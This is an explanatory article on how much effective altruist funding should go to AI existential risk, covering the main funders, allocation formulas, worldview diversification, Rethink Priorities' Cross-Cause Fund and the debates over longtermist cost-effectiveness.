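# How much of effective altruist giving should go to AI existential risk: changing recommendations and the disputes over them

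## Effective altruism, its causes, and what "share" means

Effective altruism is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with money and careers. People at two young charities, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, coined the term in 2012 when they founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*. Tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries now apply the ideas, but they have never agreed on how to divide the money. Their longest-running dispute is over how much of the total should go to preventing advanced AI from wiping out humanity or permanently ruining its prospects. Since about 2012, leading figures' answers have ranged from almost nothing to most of it.

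Effective altruism starts from the claim that some charities do far more good than others with the same money. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's introduction for newcomers, puts the difference at a hundredfold or even a thousandfold. If that is even roughly right, a donor does far more good by choosing well than by giving a little extra. Donors are also meant to choose impartially, without regard to a beneficiary's nationality or, for many in the movement, species or date of birth. A great many problems are therefore candidates for the same dollars, and the movement calls each broad problem a cause area.

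Global health is the most familiar cause. Insecticide-treated bednets can save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, while governments in rich countries typically spend over $1 million to save a life. Animal welfare work mostly concerns factory farming, which holds nearly ten billion land animals a year in the United States. Advocates against it there have about $97 million to spend, compared with about $5 billion for pet shelters. Biosecurity covers the prevention of pandemics, including engineered ones. Work on AI includes policy and technical research, much of it on alignment, the problem of keeping AI systems true to human values as their abilities surpass ours. Donors also fund the movement itself, including conferences, student groups, fundraising, and research into which causes matter most. This spending is hard to count because it does good only through the causes its recruits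 and donors choose, so a dollar spent on a student group may turn out to have supported work on AI.

Existential risk is a wider idea than extinction. 80,000 Hours (2026), which gives career advice, describes the stakes of advanced AI as humanity dying out or losing the ability to shape its own future, and lists extreme concentration of power among the dangers. A permanent AI-backed tyranny would therefore qualify even if billions of people survived, while job losses and biased algorithms would not, however serious they are. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, gives existential risks great weight because extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Longtermist causes are those justified mainly by their effect on the long-run future. AI is the largest of these causes, which also include biosecurity. People can fund them without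 being longtermists, and some who work on catastrophic risks think the danger to people already alive is reason enough.

### How the movement compares causes

The usual first test of a cause has three parts, as described by Coefficient Giving (2025), the movement's largest grantmaker. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how badly. Neglectedness is greater when the problem attracts less philanthropic money, in which case a new dollar should achieve more. Tractability is how much further progress more funding could buy.

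Lead poisoning illustrates the test. It causes around a million deaths a year, about as many as tuberculosis or malaria. Until 2024 philanthropists spent only $10 million to $15 million a year on it, less than 1 percent of the funding for either disease. Bangladesh had shown that progress was possible. After a study found lead in turmeric and the food authority acted, blood lead levels there fell by roughly 30 percent. The evidence for AI on the same three criteria is much softer. 80,000 Hours points to the existential stakes, a workforce of only a few thousand, and laws and norms that are still forming and so can be influenced. Most of the later disagreement starts from the fact that nobody can measure a fall in the probability of an AI catastrophe the way a clinic measures lead in blood.

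A stricter version turns the test into a multiplication:

good per extra dollar = (good done per percent of the problem solved) × (percent solved per percent of extra resources) × (percent of extra resources per extra dollar)

The three factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness, and their percentages cancel when the factors are multiplied. An extra $1 million enlarges a $10 million field by 10 percent and a $1 billion field by 0.1 percent, so a cause that scores well because it has little funding will score worse as money arrives. This has happened to some extent with AI risk since 2015. In the looser version, where people give each factor a score, the same fact can count twice. A problem may look important only because nobody has worked on it, and then get a second high score for neglectedness. A problem may also be neglected because it is hopeless, as Cari Tuna, one of the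 movement's two biggest donors, points out in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Both versions rank uses of the next dollar, but neither gives the percentage of donations that a cause should receive.

### Who decides where the money goes

Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, set up the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. Moskovitz and Tuna report in *Our Story* that it has distributed more than $5 billion. Good Ventures has no staff, and Coefficient Giving does the research and recommends the grants. Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014, became independent in June 2017 and adopted its present name in November 2025. Its *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) acknowledges that for most of its history it operated mainly as outsourced staff for Good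 Ventures. It now also advises other donors, who gave over $200 million through it in 2025. It spreads money across several moral and empirical outlooks, a policy known as worldview diversification.

So the views of one couple and their advisers matter more than anyone else's, and the couple and the advisers have not always had the same priorities. Tuna told Stanford PACS that for most of her time in philanthropy she cared most about global health and did not fully share the urgency of her colleagues working on AI. She came to share it over years of watching the technology advance. Meanwhile, the AI grants went ahead on the judgment of people she trusted.

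GiveWell recommends evidence-backed global health programmes, and more than 150,000 donors have used its research to give over $2 billion. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving are separate organisations, and each decides how to allocate its own resources (GiveWell, 2017), although Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving and sits on GiveWell's board. Money given to GiveWell's recommended charities goes to global health however strong the case for AI becomes. When GiveWell grows faster than everything else, AI's share of the movement's giving falls even if nobody has changed their mind.

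The Survival and Flourishing Fund is at the other end. It recommends grants for Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Its 2025 round came to $34.33 million, most of it for work on AI, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. For 2026, the fund estimated a total of $20 million to $40 million and added small separate rounds for animal welfare and climate change.

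Less is known about how much smaller donors give. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income, and over 10,000 have done so. Its *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) reports that its wider community of about 20,000 pledgers and donors records some $80 million in donations a year across causes. But the organisation can directly see donations from only about 30 percent of its pledgers, and it does not know how many of the rest are keeping their pledge. Some small donors use EA Funds, four pooled funds for global health, animal welfare, the long-term future and the movement's infrastructure. Many in the movement follow charity evaluators' recommendations very closely, according to the encyclopedia entry *Effective altruism*, so a few researchers influence where a great deal of other people's money goes.

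Two other organisations mainly steer people. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs conferences, supports hundreds of local groups and hosts the movement's main online forum, and it has housed EA Funds since July 2025. In *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* (August 2024), its chief executive, Zach, committed the Centre to promoting the movement's principles ahead of any single cause. He also said that when the Centre has to choose between causes, it has given AI safety the most attention, and that he expected this to continue.

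Giving What We Can started in 2009, when effective altruism's forerunners were mostly concerned with global poverty. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument about AI risk to a wide audience in 2014, Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, and 80,000 Hours put AI at the top of its list in 2016. In November 2022 the movement lost a major new source of money when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month. The Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes shrank somewhat in 2023 and 2024, then grew again. In April 2025 80,000 Hours narrowed its work to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. By early 2026 people in the movement were preparing for large gifts from the newly rich staff of the AI company Anthropic.

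### What a share can mean

Two people can quote very different figures for AI's share and both be right, because one may mean the recommended share and the other the actual share. The recommended share is the percentage of the movement's resources that a person or body says should go to a cause. The actual share is the percentage that the cause receives in a given period. The two differ because donors tie gifts to a cause, good projects take time to find, and multi-year grants from earlier years are still running. Ranking a cause first does not specify either share. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) still ranks AI as the top problem, but adds that not everyone who wants the most impact from a career should work on it. Similarly, an organisation's decision to put nearly all its own effort into AI does not necessarily mean it recommends that the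 whole movement do so.

More money for AI does not necessarily mean a larger share of giving. Suppose a movement spends $100 million in a year, $20 million of it on AI. The next year, AI spending doubles to $40 million, but a new donor who funds malaria work raises the total to $250 million. AI's share falls from 20 percent to 16 percent.

Counting people instead of money gives yet another share. Suppose the same movement had 500 full-time workers in its first year, 200 of them on AI. AI then has 20 percent of the money and 40 percent of the people. Combining the two figures requires a dollar value for labour. At $100,000 per person-year, AI's combined share is 27 percent, and at $400,000 it is 33 percent. (Grants already pay many of those salaries, so the combined figure may count some resources twice.) The real movement has a similar gap. In rough estimates for 2019, global health had a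 far larger share of the money than of the most committed members. This makes sense because a huge workforce outside the movement already delivers health programmes, whereas AI risk had no such workforce.

Many figures cited as "AI" cover all longtermist causes, including biosecurity and nuclear risk. AI is hard to separate from other causes even with careful accounting. 80,000 Hours counts biological threats made worse by AI as part of its AI work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list, mostly AI organisations, includes $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. Good Ventures has funded the biochemist David Baker's use of AI to design vaccines, which involves AI but would not be considered a grant against existential risk.

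A year's spending can also be divided between causes very differently from the wealth behind it. In the invented movement, the $20 million for AI might come from one donor who holds $2 billion and gives away 1 percent a year, while the $80 million for other causes comes from salaries and is all spent that year. AI then has a fifth of the spending but over 95 percent of the money that donors have set aside. Moskovitz and Tuna intend to give away the vast majority of their fortune within their lifetimes, so one year's grants are weak evidence of how they will eventually divide the whole. Such evidence is even weaker for the Anthropic money. When Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* appeared in March 2026, most of that money was still company stock, and the donors had yet to choose their causes.

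People most often miss the distinction between the average dollar and the next one. Marginal value is the good that the next dollar does in a cause, and it usually falls as the best projects get funded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund bases its whole process on marginal value. Each evaluator draws a curve for every applicant, showing how much good successive dollars would do there, and software uses the curves to simulate how the money would be divided. A superb organisation can get nothing if others have already funded its best work. Likewise, a donor can believe that AI should get half of the movement's spending and still give the next $1,000 to bednets, because AI already gets more than half.

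## How an ideal share can be calculated

The simplest way to calculate an ideal share is to compare how much good the next dollar would do in each cause. If another $1 million would prevent 300 deaths in expectation when spent on AI risk and 200 when spent on global health, moving $1 million from health to AI saves about 100 more lives. As money moves, each extra dollar does less good in AI and more in health, so the gap narrows. The split is ideal when the next dollar does equal good in both causes, because no transfer can then improve the total. Economists call this equalising marginal value. One cause should get everything if its next dollar would still do more good than the other's after it has absorbed the whole budget.

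### From weights to percentages

A percentage requires an assumption about how fast returns fall as funding grows. A common one gives each cause i a weight w and sets

value of the next dollar in cause i = wᵢ ÷ xᵢ^η

where xᵢ is the money already in the cause. The weights compare causes at equal funding. If AI has a weight of 4 and global health a weight of 1, the next dollar would do four times as much good in AI if both had the same budget. The exponent η (eta) controls how quickly good opportunities run out. When η is 1, doubling a cause's funding halves the value of its next dollar, a pattern known as logarithmic returns. Doubling the funding cuts that value by only 29 percent when η is 0.5, and by 75 percent when η is 2.

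At the optimum, wᵢ ÷ xᵢ^η is the same for every cause, so optimal spending on each cause is proportional to wᵢ^(1/η). With weights of 4 to 1 and η at 1, the money divides 4 to 1 and AI gets 80 percent. With η at 0.5, the ratio is 4 squared, or 16 to 1, and AI gets 94 percent. With η at 2, the ratio is the square root of 4, or 2 to 1, and AI gets 67 percent.

| AI's weight relative to the alternative | AI's share, η = 0.5 | AI's share, η = 1 | AI's share, η = 2 |
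|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 to 1 | 94% | 80% | 67% |
| 10 to 1 | 99% | 91% | 76% |
| 1,000 to 1 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 97% |

A donor who thinks AI work is 1,000 times as valuable as the alternative at equal funding, but still recommends giving it half, must be relying on something other than diminishing returns. The formula can also be used to infer the weight ratio from a recommended share. A recommendation of 90 percent is a 9 to 1 split, which implies a weight ratio of 3 if η is 0.5 and 81 if η is 2. Two people can therefore recommend the same share while disagreeing by a factor of 27 about how much AI matters.

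Errors in the weights can greatly change the ideal share. With logarithmic returns, if the true ratio could be ten times higher or lower than the earlier 4 to 1, AI's ideal share is anywhere from 29 to 98 percent. Tenfold errors are easy to make because AI's weight is the product of guesses about the danger, how far a dollar reduces it, and the value of what would be lost.

### Other people's money

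Returns in a cause depend on all the money spent on it, including money from outside the movement. Suppose AI and one other cause have equal weights and logarithmic returns. The movement has 100 units to give, and outsiders already spend 40 units on AI and nothing on the other cause. The combined total is 140, so each cause should have 70. The movement should therefore give 30 units to AI, which is 30 percent of its own money, even though AI should receive half of the combined spending. With weights of 4 to 1 in AI's favor, AI should have 112 of the 140 units, so the movement should give it 72, compared with 80 if outsiders spent nothing.

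Outside money can also push the movement towards AI. If outsiders spend 400 units on global health and 40 on AI, equal weights imply a total of 270 units for each cause, so the movement should give all of its 100 units to AI. This is the neglectedness argument, and it holds only if outside money buys things comparable to what the movement would fund. Much government health spending goes to hospitals and does little to reduce the opportunities to fund cheap bednets. Likewise, an AI company's safety budget may mostly make products more reliable. If only half of the 40 outside units in the first example address existential risk, the movement should give AI 40 units instead of 30.

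Outsiders may also change their plans in response. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, which describes the research organisation's model for dividing donations between causes, notes that one funder's grant can attract other funders or crowd them out, which the movement calls funging. If outsiders in the equal-weights example withdraw half a unit from AI for every unit the movement adds, and spend it on neither cause, the movement's best contribution drops from 30 units to 10. If each unit instead attracts another half unit from outside, the best contribution rises to about 37. Funders seldom know what others would have done, so Rethink Priorities leaves these reactions out of its calculation and tries to limit the problem by choosing funds whose managers are in touch with other grantmakers.

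### Where the rule breaks down

Equalising marginal value works when returns fall steadily, but some projects achieve nothing until they reach a certain size. A campaign for a new law, for example, may fail if it gets only half the money it needs. As an extreme case, suppose the good done in each of two causes equals the square of the amount spent on it. Splitting 100 units evenly produces 50² + 50² = 5,000, while giving everything to either cause produces 10,000. The even split equalises marginal value, yet it does the least good of any way to spend the 100 units.

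A single curve for "AI" also averages over very different projects. Rethink Priorities (2026) argues that donors should compare interventions directly, because they fund particular interventions and these vary enormously within a cause. By its count, only 2 percent of the movement's research on priorities in 2025 compared interventions across causes. Projects within AI policy can harm each other, since one group's blunder may turn legislators against the rest. Causes also overlap, since an AI catastrophe would cut short the benefits of malaria prevention, and protective equipment stockpiled for pandemics would help protect people if someone used an AI system to make a pathogen.

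The formula works only if every weight is in the same unit. Donors can compare two malaria programmes by lives saved, but they have no agreed way to convert a hen's release from a cage, or a slightly lower chance of extinction, into that unit.

### How one cause can take everything

A donor who maximises expected value averages over such uncertainty. In an example from Open Philanthropy in January 2018, a donor thinks it equally likely that a chicken's interests count 1 percent as much as a human's and that they count for nothing, so the donor values them at the average, 0.5 percent. Suppose a dollar spent on cage-free campaigns improves 1,000 chicken-years, while the best global health charities need $500 to improve one human year by the same amount. The campaigns then do 2,500 times as much good per dollar. If that ratio holds at equal funding, the donor would give 98 percent of the money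 to the chicken campaigns even if returns diminish steeply (η = 2).

Counting future generations can produce far larger ratios. The analysis gives a chance of well over 10 percent of eventually deciding that preventing extinction is worth at least a trillion times what a count of present lives suggests. Even a 10 percent chance of a trillionfold ratio averages out to 100 billion, so averaging directs almost all giving to longtermist work unless a dollar's effect on the risk is minuscule. But such ratios depend on strong assumptions about the future. *The CURVE Sequence*, a series of Rethink Priorities reports, finds that the value of reducing existential risk is astronomical only under a select few assumptions. The series reports that when Laura Duffy counted only the next few generations, she found that such work might not be orders of magnitude better than the best options in other causes.

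The average also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. The donor above measured everything in human lives. In chicken lives, a human is worth 100 on one view and an astronomical number, say a billion, on the other. The average is then about 500 million, which strongly favors helping humans and reverses the earlier recommendation, even though the donor's beliefs have not changed.

### Dividing money among worldviews

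Open Philanthropy's alternative was worldview diversification. A worldview here means a set of highly debatable beliefs about values, facts and method that favours a certain kind of giving. Open Philanthropy planned to divide its capital into buckets, chiefly one for the long-run future, one for people in the nearer term, and one for both people and animals in the nearer term. Staff would then spend each bucket on whatever did the most good by that worldview's standard, without having to decide how many hens equal a future person in value.

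If the longtermist bucket holds 40 percent of the money and staff spend 70 percent of that on AI, AI gets 28 percent of the total. New evidence about AI has a limited effect on this figure. Raising AI's part of the bucket from 70 to 90 percent adds 8 points, and even at 100 percent AI gets no more than 40 percent of the total unless another bucket also pays for it. Another bucket could, since Open Philanthropy thought the benefits to people alive today might be enough to justify some work on catastrophic risks. If a human-centred bucket with 30 percent of the money spent a fifth of it on AI, AI's total would rise from 28 to 34 percent.

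Diversification greatly reduces the damage from errors in the weights. Suppose AI gets 70 percent of the longtermist bucket, a 7 to 3 split. With logarithmic returns, a tenfold error in that ratio would put AI's share of the total at 8 or 38 percent, depending on the direction, compared with 29 or 98 percent in the earlier test. But the size of the bucket now matters most, and the method gives little guidance on how to set it. Open Philanthropy used equal buckets as a first pass, an approach described in the analysis as "blunt and unprincipled", and expected to recommend at least half for longtermist work. It planned to adjust for how plausible each worldview seemed and to allow deals between worldviews, so that more capital would go wherever opportunities were unusually good. The funders would make the final decision.

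AI's share under equal division also depends on how people count worldviews. Open Philanthropy noted that both longtermism and concern for the near term come in a human-centred and an animal-inclusive version, making four worldviews. It merged the two longtermist versions because they have nearly the same practical implications. At 70 percent of longtermist money, AI gets 23 percent of the total if three worldviews split it equally, and 35 percent if four do, since two of the four are longtermist.

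One argument for dividing the money anyway is fairness. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* likens the arrangement to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree to share any winnings. People with different values would have accepted a similar deal before they knew who would become rich. This is persuasive if worldviews are like people with claims on the money, but less so if they are one donor's guesses about the truth, because an investor has no obligation to bet equally on every theory about the stock market.

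The practical reasons for funding several causes are stronger. A funder with staff in several causes can shift its giving if its best guess changes, and it can give useful advice to a wider range of donors. It also learns more from its results. If Open Philanthropy had spent everything on catastrophic risks, it could not have observed most of its impact.

Another reason concerns rare opportunities. In Open Philanthropy's chicken example, a donor finds a neglected treatment that would improve 2 million years of human life for $1 million. This is about 1,000 times better than the usual global health grant, but less than half as good per dollar as the cage-free campaigns. A strict maximiser would turn it down. Open Philanthropy saw a strong intuitive case for funding it, because doing so would mean a modest loss by one worldview's standards and an extraordinary gain by another's.

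### Voting and bargaining

Buckets are one way to combine conflicting views, and Rethink Priorities built its Moral Parliament Tool to compare several. A user fills a parliament with delegates for different moral outlooks, in proportion to how much they believe each one, and picks a procedure for dividing money among 19 hypothetical projects. The tool scores each project by each outlook's standards, accounting for who benefits, when they live, how large the benefit would be and how likely the project is to fail or backfire.

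The researchers modeled one parliament on the movement, using moral views reported in the 2019 EA Survey. Two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. The money could go to nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk.

| Procedure | How it works | Where the money went |
|---|---|---|
| My favourite theory | Follow the outlook with the most support | Catastrophic-risk projects |
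| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | Average each project's value across outlooks, weighted by belief | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Look for projects that many outlooks rank highly | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Look for projects that many outlooks find acceptable | All three causes, with little for standard global health |
| Moral marketplace and Nash bargaining | Give each outlook part of the budget; under Nash bargaining they can also make deals | The widest spread of projects |

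The same moral beliefs produced outcomes ranging from a concentrated bet to a broad portfolio. The outcome also depended on facts about the projects. One project, the Cassandra Fund, which raises public awareness of existential threats in order to pass safety laws, did poorly at first. When the researchers made its scale ten times larger, it won strong support under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, but not under approval voting. On the view that only people alive now matter, such a change makes no difference, however large it is.

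These results show how the procedures behave, but they are weak evidence about what share of giving should go to AI risk, because the projects were hypothetical. The researchers also chose default scales that made each outlook's rankings look intuitive, so the tool cannot independently confirm those intuitions.

### A published split, and what moves it

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities began applying a related model to real donations through its Cross-Cause Fund. The model first simulates how much good each of several existing funds would do with extra money. It then scores those results under different worldviews, which vary in the value placed on animals and future people and in attitude to risk. Several procedures, including Nash bargaining, use the scores to divide an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million. As a fund receives money, its score for the next step falls. The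 final allocation is a weighted average of the procedures' results. The model launched with 14 worldviews and nine procedures, later cut to six.

At launch, the Cross-Cause Fund allocated 46 percent of donations to animal welfare. The other 54 percent was split among global health, biosecurity, nuclear risk and AI, so AI's share was well below the nearly 100 percent that simple expected-value reasoning can produce. The first payout was just over $700,000, according to Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*. Even if it all went to one cause, a sum that small would barely reduce the value of further donations there, so the case for splitting it rests mainly on disagreement between worldviews.

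According to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, its allocation depends at least as much on animals' moral weights, attitudes to risk and "cluelessness" as on estimates of cost-effectiveness. Cluelessness is the worry that nobody can tell whether an action's distant effects are good or bad. The organisation warns donors not to read its allocation as "we know the right split to the nearest percent". Several of the allocation's inputs directly affect AI's share.

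The result depends partly on the value assigned to the far future. Duffy, who works on the model, confirmed in the comments on the launch announcement that giving effects more than 500 years away any weight meaningfully above zero produces very large scores for catastrophic-risk funds. Some of the 14 worldviews give those effects no weight, so the others don't determine the result by themselves.

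Attitudes to risk can change which grant ranks higher. Suppose one grant has a 1 percent chance of saving 10,000 years of life and another is certain to save 50. The first ranks higher because its expected value is 100 years. Some of Rethink Priorities' worldviews discount the most extreme 2.5 percent of favourable simulations. If such a worldview counted the first grant at a tenth of its value, that grant would be worth 10 years and rank below the second. This adjustment especially affects work on AI risk if most of that work's expected value comes from a small chance of averting a catastrophe.

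Beliefs about how soon AI will transform the world affected AI's share in the model less than the simple formula would suggest. At launch, the model cut the value of all work outside AI by 40 percent, in case an AI catastrophe or upheaval made that work useless. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities chose that figure after informally asking several people, including some at AI companies. In the simple formula, with two equal causes and logarithmic returns, a 40 percent cut to the other cause raises AI's share from 50 to 63 percent, and a 90 percent cut raises it to 91 percent. But when Rethink Priorities tried a 90 percent cut in the model, AI gained little, and catastrophic risks as a whole lost money because the cut also applied to biosecurity and nuclear work. Davis's explanation was that people with a cautious worldview won't fund projects that are unlikely to succeed just because other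 causes have become less valuable.

The calculation is also weak in how it divides extinction risk among AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Small changes in that division shift large parts of the allocation, and Rethink Priorities is less confident in its split among the funds for those risks than in the rest of the allocation.

Critics of the launch version also questioned the animal inputs, which affect AI's share by changing how much money is left for it. In the quiz that lets donors run the model on their own views, the lowest non-zero setting valued a shrimp's welfare at 0.1 percent of a human's. Vasco Grilo, a frequent commenter on the movement's priorities, argued that someone could reasonably weight animals' welfare by neuron count, which would make the figure about 1,000 times lower. Nick Laing worried that researchers with backgrounds in animal welfare and catastrophic risk had made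 too many of the judgment calls. Davis replied that no organisation in the movement is unbiased and that publishing the inputs lets critics challenge specific choices. This is an advantage over choosing a percentage by intuition, although the inputs remain just as uncertain.

### How fast to spend

Money set aside for AI risk may lose most of its use once advanced AI arrives. A simple model treats this as a constant yearly chance h that the opportunity closes. Unspent money earns a return r, and each year's spending has diminishing returns with the same exponent η as before. The fraction of the remaining money to spend each year is then

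[h − (1 − η) × r] ÷ η

With a 10 percent yearly chance of closure and a 5 percent investment return, a donor should spend 10 percent a year if η is 1. If η is 0.5, good projects run out more slowly, so the rate rises to 15 percent. If η is 2, spreading the money out matters more, and the rate falls to 7.5 percent. Shorter timelines raise the rate in every case.

Donors to other causes may have a reason to wait, because advanced AI might bring large investment returns and new ways to help. Rethink Priorities therefore thinks risk-neutral donors should consider saving a decent part of their money. As a rule of thumb, it suggests giving at least 2 to 8 percent over the period before transformative AI, and more now if the donor is concerned about AI safety or doubts that such AI will arrive within a decade. The risks of saving include market crashes, expropriation and the donor's loss of motivation.

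Spending faster on AI than on other causes raises AI's share of a year's grants above its share of the capital. If a funder sets aside 28 percent of its capital for AI and spends 5 percent of both the AI money and the rest each year, AI gets 28 percent of the year's grants. If the funder raises the AI spending rate to 10 percent, AI gets 44 percent of the grants, and at 20 percent AI gets 61 percent. If it keeps the AI rate at 20 percent and slows its other giving to 3 percent because it expects better opportunities later, AI's share reaches 72 percent.

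The calculation is harder when several funders care about the same risk. If one funder expects the others to spend heavily now, it has reason to save its own money for later, when less may be available. If all of them reason this way, together they will spend too little while there is still time to reduce the risk.

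## The case for giving AI almost nothing, a minority, half or most

To use any of the formulas above, a donor first needs to estimate how much good a dollar does against AI risk compared with a dollar spent elsewhere. People who would give AI almost nothing, a minority, half or most of the money disagree partly about ethics, above all about how much future generations count. They also disagree about how far money can reduce the danger, a question that matters whichever share they favor.

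### Almost nothing

The case for giving almost nothing starts from the fact that nobody can measure how much a grant lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe. Even Greaves and MacAskill (2021), who want society to spend far more on AI safety, concede in *The case for strong longtermism* that no hard quantitative evidence guides estimates of what such work achieves. Doubts about funding it go back at least to a 2012 critique by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell.

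A long shot can be worth funding if enough is at stake, so weak evidence alone doesn't justify giving nothing. Nick Bostrom gave an extreme version of this argument in 2013. He imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which comes to about 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Critics object that if vast stakes can make up for any improbability, the whole budget could go to whichever project has the most extravagant promised payoff. They conclude that tiny probabilities should not determine decisions, however large the possible payoff.

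The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the large number instead. He accepts expected value and counts future people in full, yet still finds that reducing existential risk is worth much less than its advocates think. In the simplest model in *High risk, low reward*, every century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then

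v × (1 − r) ÷ r

An existential risk of 20 percent per century makes the future worth four centuries of life, while a risk of 0.1 percent makes it worth 999. If donors remove a fraction f of this century's risk, r, and leave later centuries as dangerous as before, the chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v ÷ r, where v is the value of one century, so the gain is f × v. Halving this century's risk therefore adds half a century's worth of value whether the risk started at 20 percent or 2 percent, and eliminating it adds one century's worth. The starting level of risk cancels out because a more dangerous world gives donors more risk to remove but a shorter future to save.

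Reducing existential risk is worth more if later centuries are better than this one, but high risk still limits that value. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from now, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present centuries. Cutting a 0.2 percent risk by a tenth is worth almost 50,000.

People who think the risk is high can avoid this result if they also think it will soon fall. Under the "time of perils" hypothesis, humanity faces a few dangerous centuries and then, if it survives, a long period of safety. The table gives Thorstad's values for removing a tenth of this century's risk when each dangerous century carries a 20 percent risk. The unit is the value of one century of human life.

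| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that safety will come so soon or be so complete. Wisdom seems to grow too slowly. Greater wealth might lead societies to spend more on safety, but they would also keep developing new technology, the main source of the danger. Colonies on Mars would help against asteroids but hardly against a hostile superintelligence. However, he sets aside the possibility that matters most here, that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. If that happened within a century and later risk fell to 0.1 percent per century, cutting a 20 percent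 risk by a tenth now would be worth about 20 centuries. The evidence that AI would bring such lasting safety is thin, but a donor who expects it can accept Thorstad's mathematics and still value work on AI risk very highly.

Bostrom's "tiny" cut in risk also looks larger on inspection. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) shows that for a species to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, its risk per century must be below about two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent, so donors would have to cut it about a hundred-thousandfold and keep it that low for ten million centuries.

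The same paper reworks a published estimate for biosecurity, in which one model put the cost of saving a year of life at $18 to $50. The estimate left out every other way humanity might die out and assumed that spending now would lower biological risk in all later centuries. If the total risk from all causes is 20 percent per century and the spending lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000.

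These arguments don't justify giving nothing. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health work is about $100 per year of life, so $1 billion buys 10 million years. A century of life for 8 billion people is 800 billion years. In his simplest model, $1 billion spent on existential risk therefore matches global health if it removes one part in 80,000 of this century's risk. A donor who would give almost nothing has to believe that the money achieves less than that. Thorstad doesn't claim this, and he allows that some work on existential risk may be cost-effective for people alive today.

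*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a response to Thorstad, also replies to the objection to tiny probabilities. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to put the chance of humanity lasting a billion years either very high or very low. Uncertainty about the yearly risk also lengthens the expected future. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 0.01 percent a year, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years in one case and 10,000 in the other, an average of 5,500. Using the average of the two risks would give only about 1,800. By most estimates, an AI catastrophe is not a remote possibility. The median machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5 percent. The chance that one donor's money makes the difference is tiny, but so is the chance that one vote decides a national election.

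### The price of a life today

Leaving future generations out removes most of these difficulties. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* works out what AI safety costs per life if only people now alive count. It has five inputs:

- Donors spend $100 million a year for 30 years, or $3 billion in total.
- AI has a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, a figure from the philosopher Toby Ord.
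- The money removes 1 percent of that risk, lowering it from 10 to 9.9 percent. This comes from an old estimate by 80,000 Hours.
- The world has 8 billion people.
- The catastrophe would kill all of them.

The expected number of lives saved is 8 billion × 10% × 1%, or 8 million, so each life costs $375. Saving a life with bednets cost about $4,500 when the post appeared and costs about $5,500 now, so at current prices a dollar spent on AI would save roughly 15 times as many lives in expectation.

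If the same $3 billion removes one-hundredth as much risk, it saves 80,000 people at $37,500 each, and bednets save about seven times as many people per dollar. The two causes are equally cost-effective when $3 billion removes about 0.07 percent of the risk.

| Share of AI risk that $3 billion removes | Cost per life if the risk is 10% | Cost per life if the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $375 | $3,750 |
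| 0.1% | $3,750 | $37,500 |
| 0.01% | $37,500 | $375,000 |

Nobody has evidence good enough to choose a row with confidence. The $375 estimate assumes that 80,000 Hours meant 1 percent of the risk, but it was unclear whether it meant a full percentage point, which would cut the cost per life to $37.50. The estimate is also an average for the whole programme. In a comment under *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, an 80,000 Hours newsletter writer guessed that, after tens of billions of dollars of spending on existential risk, further donations would do 10 to 100 times less good than the first billion. Saving the next life would then cost $3,750 to $37,500, a range that includes the cost of saving a life with bednets.

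Another commenter pointed out that many of today's 8 billion people will die of other causes before the century ends. If half have died before the catastrophe, the $375 figure doubles to $750, and the survivors would have fewer years left to live than a young child saved from malaria.

AI work competes for donations with animal welfare work as well as bednets. The post put animal welfare work at a very rough $450 for the equivalent of a human life, almost the same as AI. However, a donor who strictly counted only beings alive today would have to reject most animal welfare work, because farmed chickens live from 40 days to two years and reforms mainly help birds that have not yet hatched.

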